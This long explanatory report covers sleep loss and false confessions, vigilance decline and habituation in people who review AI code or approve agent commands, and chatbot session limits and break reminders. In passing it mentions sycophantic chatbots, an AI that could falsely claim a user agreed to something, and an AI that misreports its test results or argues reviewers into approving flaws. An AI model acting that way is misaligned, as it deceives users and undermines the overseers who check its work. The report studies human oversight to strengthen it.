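The share of students who signed at the first request was 2.75 times as high among the sleepless students. Their odds of signing were 4.5 times as high, which is easy to misread as meaning they were 4.5 times as likely to sign. Sleep loss had a larger effect on students who had tended to give quick, wrong answers to logic puzzles a week earlier.

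Asking a second time also worked on people who had slept, and more than doubled the number who signed. This doesn't show that the first request made them easier to persuade, because repeated requests can produce many more signatures even if each has about the same chance of success. The success rates of the two requests are also hard to compare, because the second went only to people who had already refused.

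This is good evidence that a sleepless night makes people more willing to sign something false, at least when the consequences are unclear. Frenda and colleagues acknowledge that the students did not know what would happen if they signed, whereas a murder suspect knows that a confession could mean prison. The students also didn't have to explain how they had done it, as police would normally require. The researchers didn't test whether sleep loss also produces more true confessions. They reported only whether students signed, which doesn't show whether the students believed the accusation, since some may have signed just so they could go to bed.

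Sleep loss can also make people less forthcoming in an interview. Sleep Review describes an experiment in which 120 people either slept normally or lost about one night's sleep over two days, and then answered questions about illegal acts they had admitted to. Those who had slept less disclosed less. This result is compatible with Frenda's if tired people choose whatever takes the least effort, since typing a name was the easiest option for Frenda's students and describing a past offence takes work.

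Krizan and Curran's (2024) review of this research, *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, similarly argues that people who need sleep want to withdraw and save effort, which could lead them to comply. Sleep loss also impairs memory and flexible thinking, which might make false evidence more likely to confuse them. Krizan and Curran say that researchers still need to establish how extreme the fatigue has to be to have these effects.

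### Leading questions and pressure

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson developed a test that distinguishes two ways people can be suggestible during questioning. Test-takers hear a short story and answer questions about it, some of which are misleading. The first score, called yield, measures how often they accept the misleading suggestions. The examiner then tells them they have made mistakes and asks the questions again. The second score, called shift, measures how often they change their answers.

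Yield depends largely on memory and thinking, while shift is more closely related to anxiety and self-esteem. How well someone remembers details therefore doesn't determine whether they back down when an examiner criticises their answers.

People who score high on such tests seem more likely to confess falsely. In a meta-analysis that Kassin and colleagues cite, the difference in suggestibility was 1.09 SD in studies of real suspects and prisoners, but 0.33 SD in experiments. The figure for real cases may be too high, because researchers often can't verify whether a confession was false. The experimental figure may be too low, because experimenters can't ethically apply as much pressure as police do.

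The psychologist Mark Blagrove found in 1996 that sleep loss made people more suggestible to leading questions. *Effects of sleep loss on confidence-accuracy relationships for reasoning and eyewitness memory* (Blagrove and Akehurst, 2000) compared 48 people who had been awake for 29 to 50 hours with 45 who had slept. The sleepless group was more suggestible on Gudjonsson's test but remained confident in the answers the questions had suggested, even though they underestimated how well they had done on reasoning tests. Tired people may therefore know that they are thinking badly without noticing that someone has led them to an answer.

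A normal day awake is probably not enough to produce the effect. In a study by van Rijn that used the same test, people had no more false memories after 12 hours awake than after 12 hours that included a night's sleep.

### Limits on interrogation time

Kassin and colleagues recommend limits, or at least flexible guidelines, on how long police can hold and question a suspect. Officers would need a supervisor's permission to go beyond the limit, and again at regular intervals after that. They say the guidelines should account for breaks and for time in detention before the questioning, but they don't recommend a particular number of hours.

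John E. Reid and Associates, the company that teaches the Reid technique, agrees in *New York Times article of false confessions* that excessively long interrogations make false confessions more likely. It advises investigators to reconsider the suspect's status if they have made no progress in four hours. The law in England and Wales requires at least eight hours of continuous rest in any 24. The US Supreme Court has ruled that 36 hours of continuous interrogation is coercive in itself.

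Another option is to count the hours since a suspect last slept. Neuroscience News' *Exhaustion Loophole* reports that researchers have proposed that courts treat 24 hours awake as low to moderate impairment and 48 hours as high. This makes some sense, because a two-hour interview at 4 a.m. may be riskier than a five-hour one after a good night's sleep.

No study has found a point at which the risk rises sharply, so four hours is a practical rule rather than a measured safety limit. Applying it to chatbot sessions would be a mistake.

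### How a chatbot conversation differs

The table compares an accusatory interrogation in the United States with an ordinary conversation with a chatbot.

| Feature | Police interrogation | Chatbot conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to leave | Police can hold a suspect they have arrested | The user can close the app |
| Power over consequences | Officers can influence whether the suspect goes home or faces charges | The chatbot usually controls nothing the user needs |
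| Isolation | Police impose it | The user may be alone but can contact other people |
| Sleep | Questioning can continue through the night | The user decides when to stop, but may stay up all night |
| Persistence | Officers reject denials and keep asking | The chatbot waits for the user to write, and often gives way |
| False claims of evidence | Officers may invent evidence about what the suspect did | The chatbot may make false claims, usually about other things |

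The first two rows matter most. Suspects are tempted to confess because confessing seems to be the only way to end the questioning. An exhausted chatbot user can leave without agreeing to anything, and is more likely to do that than to make a false admission. This is a good reason not to treat 16-hour interrogations as a model of what long chats do to people.

Some people can't just walk away from a conversation with an AI. If a company uses one to handle refunds, or a government uses one to assess benefit claims, someone who needs the money may accept a false account of events to get the process over with. Police could also use an AI to question suspects, in which case most of the pressures of an interrogation would remain.

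Kassin and colleagues also cite research in which suspects felt less free to leave than observers thought they were. Someone who depends on a companion chatbot might similarly find it harder to log off than an outsider would expect. But being reluctant to end an enjoyable conversation is very different from wanting to escape one and being unable to.

An AI could be as persistent as an interrogator if a company instructed it to keep pressing. It doesn't get tired, and Frenda's experiment shows that even one repeated request can make a difference. But most chatbots are more likely to be sycophantic, going along with the user's account rather than pushing against it as a police officer does with a suspect's.

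The effects of sleep loss are the most likely to carry over to AI, because they don't depend on who is asking. Frenda's students were not in custody, and they only had to type their names. A person who has been awake all night might be similarly quick to accept a chatbot's false claim or approve something it has drafted. If they are also isolated, nobody is likely to point out the mistake. The danger may be greater if the chatbot supports an idea the user already had, because the idea then goes unchallenged. These are guesses, because none of the experiments tested how sleep-deprived people respond to an AI.

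False evidence could also persuade people in conversations with an AI, even short ones. A chatbot that stores information from past chats could wrongly tell a user that they said or agreed to something months ago. The user might believe it, especially if they trusted its records more than their own memory. But they could often check the old conversation, whereas a suspect usually can't check whether the police have the evidence they describe.

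## What happens to the judgment of people who check AI output every day?

People who regularly review AI-written code approve more of it as they gain experience. The code may have improved over that time, so nobody has shown that their judgement gets worse. Older research on radar operators, baggage screeners and radiologists gives more reason for concern. People miss more problems when problems are rare, when a machine is usually right and when they have been watching for a long time. All three conditions can apply to people who check AI output for a living, and unlike most chatbot users, they can't stop when they get bored.

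### Two ways to approve a mistake

Several kinds of work involve checking AI output. Data raters compare a model's answers and choose the better one, and companies use those choices to train later models. Testers try to provoke dangerous or dishonest behaviour and judge the replies. Code reviewers read an AI's proposed changes to a program, then approve them or ask for corrections. People who use AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, may have to approve individual actions, such as running a command or deleting a file.

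Any of these people may approve something bad because the AI has argued them into it, or because they have stopped checking. Only the first is persuasion in the usual sense, since an agent's explanation can't convince a reviewer who doesn't read it. The two also need different remedies. Rest may help a reviewer who has stopped paying attention, but it won't reveal the flaw in a misleading argument. Someone who has accepted such an argument needs to hear the other side or see independent evidence, neither of which will help a reviewer who isn't reading.

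An approval looks the same whether the AI persuaded the reviewer or the reviewer had stopped checking. A supervisor could learn more by picking a few approvals and asking the reviewer what the change did and why it was safe. A persuaded reviewer should be able to repeat the AI's reasons, while one who had stopped checking would probably struggle.

### Watching for something rare

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. His laboratory studies, published from 1948, established that people get worse at detecting rare events the longer they monitor for them, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that detection had clearly declined after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour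 break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. The size of the decline varies by task. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% over 30 minutes of monotonous work.

Psychologists still disagree about the cause. People may become worse at telling a real signal from noise, become more reluctant to report one, or stop looking for a while. Signal detection theory separates the first two with a pair of formulas:

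d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of real problems that a person reports, and F is the share of harmless cases they wrongly report. z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the person distinguishes problems from harmless cases. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant they are to report a problem.

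Suppose a code reviewer catches 90% of bad changes and wrongly objects to 10% of good ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.56 and a c of 0. If c rises to 0.8 and d′ stays the same, the reviewer catches only about 68% of bad changes and objects to about 2% of good ones. The reviewer misses about three times as many bad changes as before, despite being just as able to recognise them.

This is roughly what happens when people search for something rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Making targets rare raised the criterion (how much evidence people needed before reporting a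 target) by 1.80 SD, but had no clear effect on sensitivity (how well they could tell whether a target was there). Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average may be lower, but an effect this large is unlikely to disappear after correcting for that.

The rarity of mistakes is therefore a problem even for a well-rested expert on the first day of the job. The problem gets worse as AI improves, because reviewers are less likely to expect a mistake when the model makes fewer of them.

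### Relying on a machine that is usually right

People show automation complacency when they check a usually reliable machine less than they should and miss failures as a result. Researchers don't count reduced checking alone as complacency, because it makes sense to check a reliable machine less often than an unreliable one. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that both experts and novices become complacent, and that this is more likely when the machine is highly reliable. In one experiment it cites, people caught more failures when the machine failed more often, but even then fewer than people doing the task by hand.

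In an influential 2010 review, the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey compared complacency with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer in place of one's own judgement. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* summarises their view that attention plays a central part in both. A heavy workload tends to make both worse. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people in medicine are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable and they are handling several tasks at the end of a shift.

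Complacency differs from ordinary monitoring failures because it depends on the machine's track record. Similarly, in feedback experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who had seen an adviser proved right became more willing to give up a correct answer. Good performance by an AI can therefore make people check less carefully for its occasional errors.

### Clicking through warnings

People can also get used to warnings. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes how network security analysts have to go through large numbers of automated alerts, most of them false. Doctors face a similar problem with software that warns them about drug interactions. A high dismissal rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the alerts, because dismissing a false alert is correct. Researchers need to know whether people dismiss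 true alerts too.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people check an AI coding agent's requests for permission. The company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the company replaced one of the agent's routine requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

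The fall from 17% to 5% is what habituation would produce, although testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. A larger problem is that about 83% missed the danger even early in the session. They may have arrived with the habit of clicking "approve", or felt they had little to lose in a test environment rather than their own project. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, so an independent replication would be valuable.

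Outside the experiment, users of the same product, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before starting work. Most requests are for harmless commands, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. People may also reject a plan because they want the job done differently, not because it is dangerous. Still, the contrast suggests that people who click through dozens of small requests can engage with a decision that seems worth their attention.

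### Seven months of code review

The most direct evidence on daily reviewers comes from public software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written changes between January and July 2025. It compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

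| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviewer asked for corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of people became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest stayed the same.

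In the same projects, the approval rate for AI-written changes rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while the rate for changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient about code in general. The AI-written changes had not become shorter, so reviewers weren't just getting easier ones.

But the study did not measure the quality of the code. The AI companies updated their agents during those months, and if the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of experience from that of the date, and found that experience explained more. The two effects are hard to separate reliably because each reviewer's experience grows as the date advances, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews.

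They think the fall in comments is a sign of habituation, since reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to comment on. The median time between an author submitting a change and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The changes probably spent the extra time in a queue, so we can't infer much from it about how long anyone spent reading.

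A second analysis of the same data further weakens the case for habituation. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, confirmed that approvals rose gradually, but found no decline in four measures of the comments' quality. Late comments were about as long as early ones, as specific about the code, and as likely to suggest a correction or ask a question. Reviewers who were losing interest might be expected to write vaguer comments. But they may have skipped some changes entirely and read the rest as carefully as before. An average of the comments they did write wouldn't show this.

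Researchers could test this by planting the same flawed changes early and late in each reviewer's experience. If reviewers caught fewer of them later, better AI code could not be the whole explanation, though reviewers might have become less watchful because errors had become rarer.

### AI company staff and data raters

No published study seems to have followed data raters or staff who test models for months while measuring how well they judged. The closest evidence about staff at an AI company is that Anthropic's engineers went from 5.4 interventions per Claude Code session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). Over the same period, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions could mean that the engineers were checking too little by December, or that they had been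 checking too much in August.

Among Anthropic's customers, experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new ones, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5%, according to the company's analysis, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). They also let more actions through without approving each one. Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who keep using a tool for months differ from those who give up on it, and users may interrupt to request a different feature rather than because they have caught a mistake.

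The best-known case of a tester whose views changed is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tested the company's language model LaMDA and said publicly in 2022 that it was sentient. Google rejected the claim and later dismissed him. Nobody had measured his beliefs beforehand, and one case can't show how often such testing changes people's minds, or whether months of testing matter more than a single striking conversation. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues is better evidence that contact with an AI can affect beliefs about AI consciousness, though its participants were members of the public rather than professional testers.

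### Learning an AI's bias

Reviewers' own standards may also drift towards the AI's, even if the AI never gives an argument. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad and half more happy. People working without AI were slightly biased, choosing "more sad" 53% of the time. An AI trained on their answers exaggerated the bias, choosing "more sad" 65% of the time.

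New participants then judged 300 sets each. For each set, they answered, saw their partner's answer and could then change their own. The researchers were mainly interested in the answers people gave before seeing their partner's. They also varied whether the partner's answers really came from the AI and what participants believed about the source. Each group had about 50 people.

| Source of the partner's answers | What participants believed | "More sad" in first answers, first block | Last block |
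|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Human | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| Human | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| Human | Human | 51.5% on average | No clear change |

Participants had therefore learned the AI's bias and applied it to faces before seeing the AI's answers for them. The AI's stronger bias and participants' belief that the source was an AI both seem to have contributed. The AI's influence accumulated, but this isn't evidence that participants became easier to persuade.

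The same process can improve people's judgment. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a group of dots was moving right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high made their estimates drift upwards by about 2 points, and by more in a follow-up with longer exposure. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large. Reviewers who are asked whether an AI has affected their standards may therefore underreport harmful influence.

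The tasks were brief and hard to judge, and nobody told participants the correct answers, which probably made the AI's answers more useful as a guide. Data raters who decide all day which of two answers is more helpful or polite can't check their decisions the way a code reviewer can by running a program, so their judgment seems more likely to drift. The drift would also be harder to notice if all the raters were drifting in the same direction.

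### Does unaided skill decline?

Reviewers who rely on AI might also lose the ability to do the work without it. Concern about this grew after a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced it. Across 1,443 patients, the share in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, according to The Hospitalist.

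The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Doctors may have found fewer growths because they were busier, even if they had lost no skill.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

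| Patients in whom doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did detectably better or worse after the AI was gone than before it arrived. In the Polish study, the odds of finding a growth after exposure to AI were 0.69 times what they had been before. The Norwegian estimate was 0.95, with a plausible range of 0.82 to 1.11, which makes a loss as large as the Polish one look unlikely for these doctors. But the Norwegian trial counted a somewhat different kind of growth, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few procedures in the final phase. Every doctor also went through the three phases in the same order, rather than a random one.

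Learning with AI might help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors. Overall, the medical evidence suggests that a loss of skill is possible, but not that it is likely. However, the doctors in these studies still examined every patient themselves. Someone who goes from writing code to approving it gets much less practice, so their risk of losing skill may be greater.

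### Planted cases and prompt feedback

Employers can plant cases with known answers in a reviewer's ordinary work and tell the reviewer right after each one whether they caught the problem. This mainly helps by making problems less rare. Airports in many countries already do this by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays of travellers' bags.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. Some students also got 50 planted displays, all with a T and followed by feedback. The planted displays raised the overall share with a T to 25%. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays when their work included planted ones, and they hardly ever reported a T that wasn't there. A concentrated burst of extra displays,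 half of them with a T, worked about as well.

This seems to conflict with the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, in which feedback after every case made the effect of rarity larger. The likely explanation is that feedback teaches people how common problems are. Reviewers who are told hundreds of times that nothing was wrong learn to expect no problems, but regularly showing them planted problems teaches them to expect more. A later experiment by Becker and colleagues supports this, since planted targets seemed to help by making targets seem more common rather than through feedback alone. Feedback still helps people learn when an AI is unreliable, as experiments by Jones and colleagues showed, but it should include enough failures to be informative.

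Planting faults for reviewers to find can add little to their workload. If a reviewer sees 200 changes a day and one is dangerous, adding ten planted dangerous changes raises the rate from 0.5% to about 5%, with only 5% more changes to review. But someone has to prepare the planted changes and make sure none of their faults reach the finished product. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that bursts of frequent targets increased false alarms in earlier research, and each false alarm takes time to investigate.

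The main weakness of planted cases is that they mainly help people find things that resemble them. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, planting mostly one letter mainly improved detection of that letter. Planted security bugs may therefore do little to help a reviewer notice that an AI has misreported its test results, and nobody can plant a kind of failure they haven't thought of.

### Judging first and hearing both sides

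Reviewers can write down their own judgement before they see the AI's. This forces them to look at the case and should reduce the immediate influence of the AI's answer. It doesn't prevent their judgement from drifting over time, because participants in the experiments by Glickman and Sharot always judged first and still learned the AI's bias. But an employer could use the recorded first judgements to check for drift, by comparing those of long-serving raters with those of new ones on the same cases.

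Reviewers who form their own judgment before seeing the AI's output do much of the work twice, which removes part of the reason for using AI. The method also suits some jobs better than others. A doctor can examine a scan before seeing the software's result, but a code reviewer can't judge an agent's change before reading it. The reviewer could at least read the code before the agent's explanation of why it is correct.

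Reading arguments for both answers might help reviewers resist an AI that argues for the wrong one. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 people, who answered difficult two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. They could question an AI they knew was right most of the time. Half of them first read its arguments for each answer.

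Reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate on questions the AI had got wrong, but did not clearly improve their accuracy overall. They got 73% correct, compared with 69% for people who hadn't read the arguments and 75% for the AI by itself. Their stated confidence also became a worse guide to whether they were right. They moved less towards the AI's answer in general, which helps only when that answer is wrong. This does more harm the more reliable the AI is, so arguments for both answers are probably best kept for cases where there is already some reason for doubt. The AI in this experiment was from the GPT-3.5 generation, and a current model could make a much better case for a false answer.

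Letting people do their own research isn't a dependable alternative. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues had participants check an AI's long answers online, and the participants became more confident even in answers that were wrong. They may have looked mainly for confirmation, or lacked the knowledge to recognise a contradiction.

### A second reviewer

A second person can catch what the first one missed, if the two work independently. If each catches a share p of the problems, together they catch:

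1 − (1 − p)²

Two reviewers who each catch 70% of problems would together catch 91%. Two who each catch 13.6%, like the testers approving an agent's commands, would together catch only 25%, for twice the work. Adding a second reviewer therefore improves careful checking but is a poor substitute for it. The combined figures are optimistic, because people tend to miss the same difficult cases. Two raters who have both spent months with the same AI may also share its bias.

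Becker and colleagues cite one visual search study in which having two people search reduced the effect of rarity and another in which it didn't, and they warn that using two people may be too expensive in practice. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. An employer who already pays for two independent reviewers may therefore gain little by replacing one of them with planted cases.

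The second reviewer can also be a machine. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't fall in longer sessions. Human testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%. But these commands were plainly dangerous, and a person who knows the project may add much more when the harm depends on context. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

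### Rotation and rest

Rotating people's work could limit the habituation and drift that build up over months. Yu and colleagues suggest limiting the share of AI-written code that any one person reviews, and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends moving people between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI. Sometimes working without AI would also maintain skills that might otherwise decline. No one has tested these schedules on people who check AI output.

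Rotating reviewers loses expertise. A reviewer who has worked on a program for a year knows which parts are fragile and what this particular AI tends to get wrong, and a replacement has to learn both. If approvals rise because reviewers have correctly learned to trust the AI with certain jobs, rotation loses that knowledge too. To keep this expertise, an organization could leave experienced reviewers in place and send a random sample of their cases to someone on another team who doesn't see the first verdict. Frequent disagreement would show where to look for a problem, though not which reviewer was right.

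*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends that the person who approves an AI's work should not benefit from its approval. Rotating reviewers or giving them rest would not remove this incentive. For example, a programmer with a deadline that evening has a reason to accept the agent's code however alert they are.

Rest breaks address the decline within a single shift. Vigilance researchers have long studied them, and even short ones can help. In one early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second breaks every five minutes markedly reduced the decline and took up roughly a tenth of the working time. People in that experiment were watching for brief signals that disappeared if they missed them. A code reviewer can reread a line, so breaks that frequent would probably be excessive and might make it harder to follow a complicated change. A reviewer could instead stop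 after a set number of approvals, or do a different kind of work for a while. Neither would do much about a habit of approving that has formed over several months.

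## Do session limits and break reminders protect users?

Session limits and break reminders probably do little to protect people from persuasion, because a chatbot can change someone's mind long before most of them take effect. Several American states require a notice every three hours, but conversations in the largest persuasion experiment lasted nine minutes on average. Limits are more likely to help someone who talks to a chatbot through the night or has become dependent on it.

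Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of breaks in chatbot use, so the case for or against them depends on what each rule requires and what other experiments suggest about the conversations it would interrupt.

### Microsoft's turn caps

Microsoft set one of the strictest limits, but did so to keep its chatbot working well. In February 2023, soon after adding a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, the company capped conversations at five turns and each user at 50 turns a day. Users who reached the five-turn cap had to start a new topic, which cleared the model's context, the earlier text it uses when writing a reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long sessions could confuse the model. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported that Bing had sometimes gone off topic or given rude replies.

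The caps were unpopular, and within about a week Microsoft raised them to six turns per conversation and 60 a day. It later added a counter that showed users how close they were to the limit. By June 2023, the caps were 30 turns per conversation and 300 a day, as Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reports.

People could still be persuaded within five turns. In the study by Moore and colleagues, the standard conversation lasted four turns, and most of the opinion change came early. Conversations in the two Hackenburg studies averaged about seven turns, so Bing's original five-turn cap would have shortened many of them, but the 30-turn cap would have affected none. Bing's users could also start a new conversation immediately, and had enough turns for ten five-turn conversations a day.

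Clearing the context could protect users if a model becomes more sycophantic as a conversation goes on. But if a company has told the model to persuade people, clearing the context could also help it do so. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI gave up its assigned position more often in later conversations, and regular resets might have kept it arguing for that position.

### OpenAI's reminders

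OpenAI chose a much gentler approach, announcing in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025) that ChatGPT would start suggesting breaks during long sessions. A pop-up tells users they have been chatting for a while and asks whether it is a good time to stop, with "Keep chatting" as one of its two buttons.

OpenAI did not specify in the announcement how many minutes or messages trigger the pop-up, and said it would keep adjusting when and how the pop-up appears. It presented the reminders as a way to keep users in control of their time. It later listed them among its measures for people in distress, alongside better access to crisis hotlines. OpenAI did not describe them as a defence against persuasion in either post.

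As it makes these adjustments, OpenAI could randomly assign users to see the pop-up after 30 minutes, after two hours or never, and measure whether they stop and how soon they come back. The next day, a chatbot could present everyone with the same argument on a new subject to test whether the reminders changed how easily they were persuaded.

### Character.AI's limits for minors

Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, introduced a reminder for all users after an hour of conversation, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. On 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, the company announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats by 25 November. Until then, they could chat for at most two hours a day, a limit the company planned to lower in stages, Fortune (2025) reported.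 Teenagers could still use the characters to make videos and stories.

The company said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A time limit only partly addresses that concern, because the concern is about the chat itself. But the company was under legal pressure, so the ban doesn't show that the reminder or the daily limit had failed.

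### Three-hour notices in the United States

California's governor signed the state legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The law covers "companion chatbots", AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default show a notice at least every three hours during a continuing interaction. The notice must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

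The user can ignore the notice and carry on. The law also doesn't define a continuing interaction, so it is unclear whether a ten-minute pause resets the time until the next notice. Its other requirements don't depend on how long an interaction lasts. For example, operators must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

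New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025 and applies to users of all ages. Operators must tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction, though they need not do so more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The governor's announcement, which Flack Broadcasting published, listed this notice under the heading "Interrupt extended use", but New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025), which contains the duty, doesn't mention or require a break. The notice might still lead some people to stop.

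Other states have mostly copied the three-hour interval. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island require a reminder every three hours for everyone, as New York does, while Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require it only for minors, as California does. Connecticut and Washington require a reminder every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. The Oregon and Washington laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

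California went further on 10 September 2026, when the governor signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. The law imposes time limits for minors and requires chatbot companies to alert parents to threats of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). An earlier version, summarised in the California Legislature's *SB 1119*, included default time limits that only a parent could change. Such a limit is much harder to ignore than a pop-up, but a teenager could still get around it with an account that gives a false age.

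### China's two-hour reminder

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants and education are exempt unless they involve such interaction.

Article 18 requires providers to remind users, after every two hours of continuous use, to watch how long they have been using the service. This is milder than an earlier draft, which would have required providers to tell users to take a break, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

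Law firms differ on who must receive the two-hour reminder. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents it as a duty towards users who show signs of excessive dependence. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation by the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa, applies that condition only to a different duty, to remind users that an AI wrote the content. The two-hour reminder is in a separate sentence and applies to everyone. The translation is probably the better guide because it follows the article sentence by sentence.

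Other articles are stricter. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and must have a mode for minors with options that include time limits. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them. Fines are modest, up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious violations and up to twice that if a violation harms someone's life or health.

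### What the rules were meant to prevent

| Limit | Who it covers | What happens | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, February 2023 | All users | The conversation ends after 5 turns | A confused model |
| ChatGPT, since August 2025 | Users in long sessions | A pop-up suggests a break | Control over one's time, and later distress |
| Character.AI, late 2025 | Under-18s | Two hours a day at first, then no open-ended chat | How open-ended chat affects teenagers |
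| California's SB 243 | Known minors | Every three hours, a notice suggests a break and says the chatbot isn't human | Self-harm, sexual content and mistaking a chatbot for a person |
| New York's 2025 law | All users | At the start and every three hours, a notice says the user isn't talking to a human | Self-harm and mistaking a chatbot for a person |
| China's Article 18 | Users of emotional companion services | Every two hours, a reminder about time spent | Dependence and addiction |

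Neither the California law nor the New York law states a reason for choosing three hours, so the concerns listed for them come from each law's duties as a whole.

California's lawmakers considered a rule more closely related to persuasion. A July 2025 version of the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) would have required operators to take reasonable steps against engagement-maximising strategies that manipulate users emotionally. It would also have extended the three-hour notice to all users. The final law omits the duty on manipulation and limits the three-hour notice to minors.

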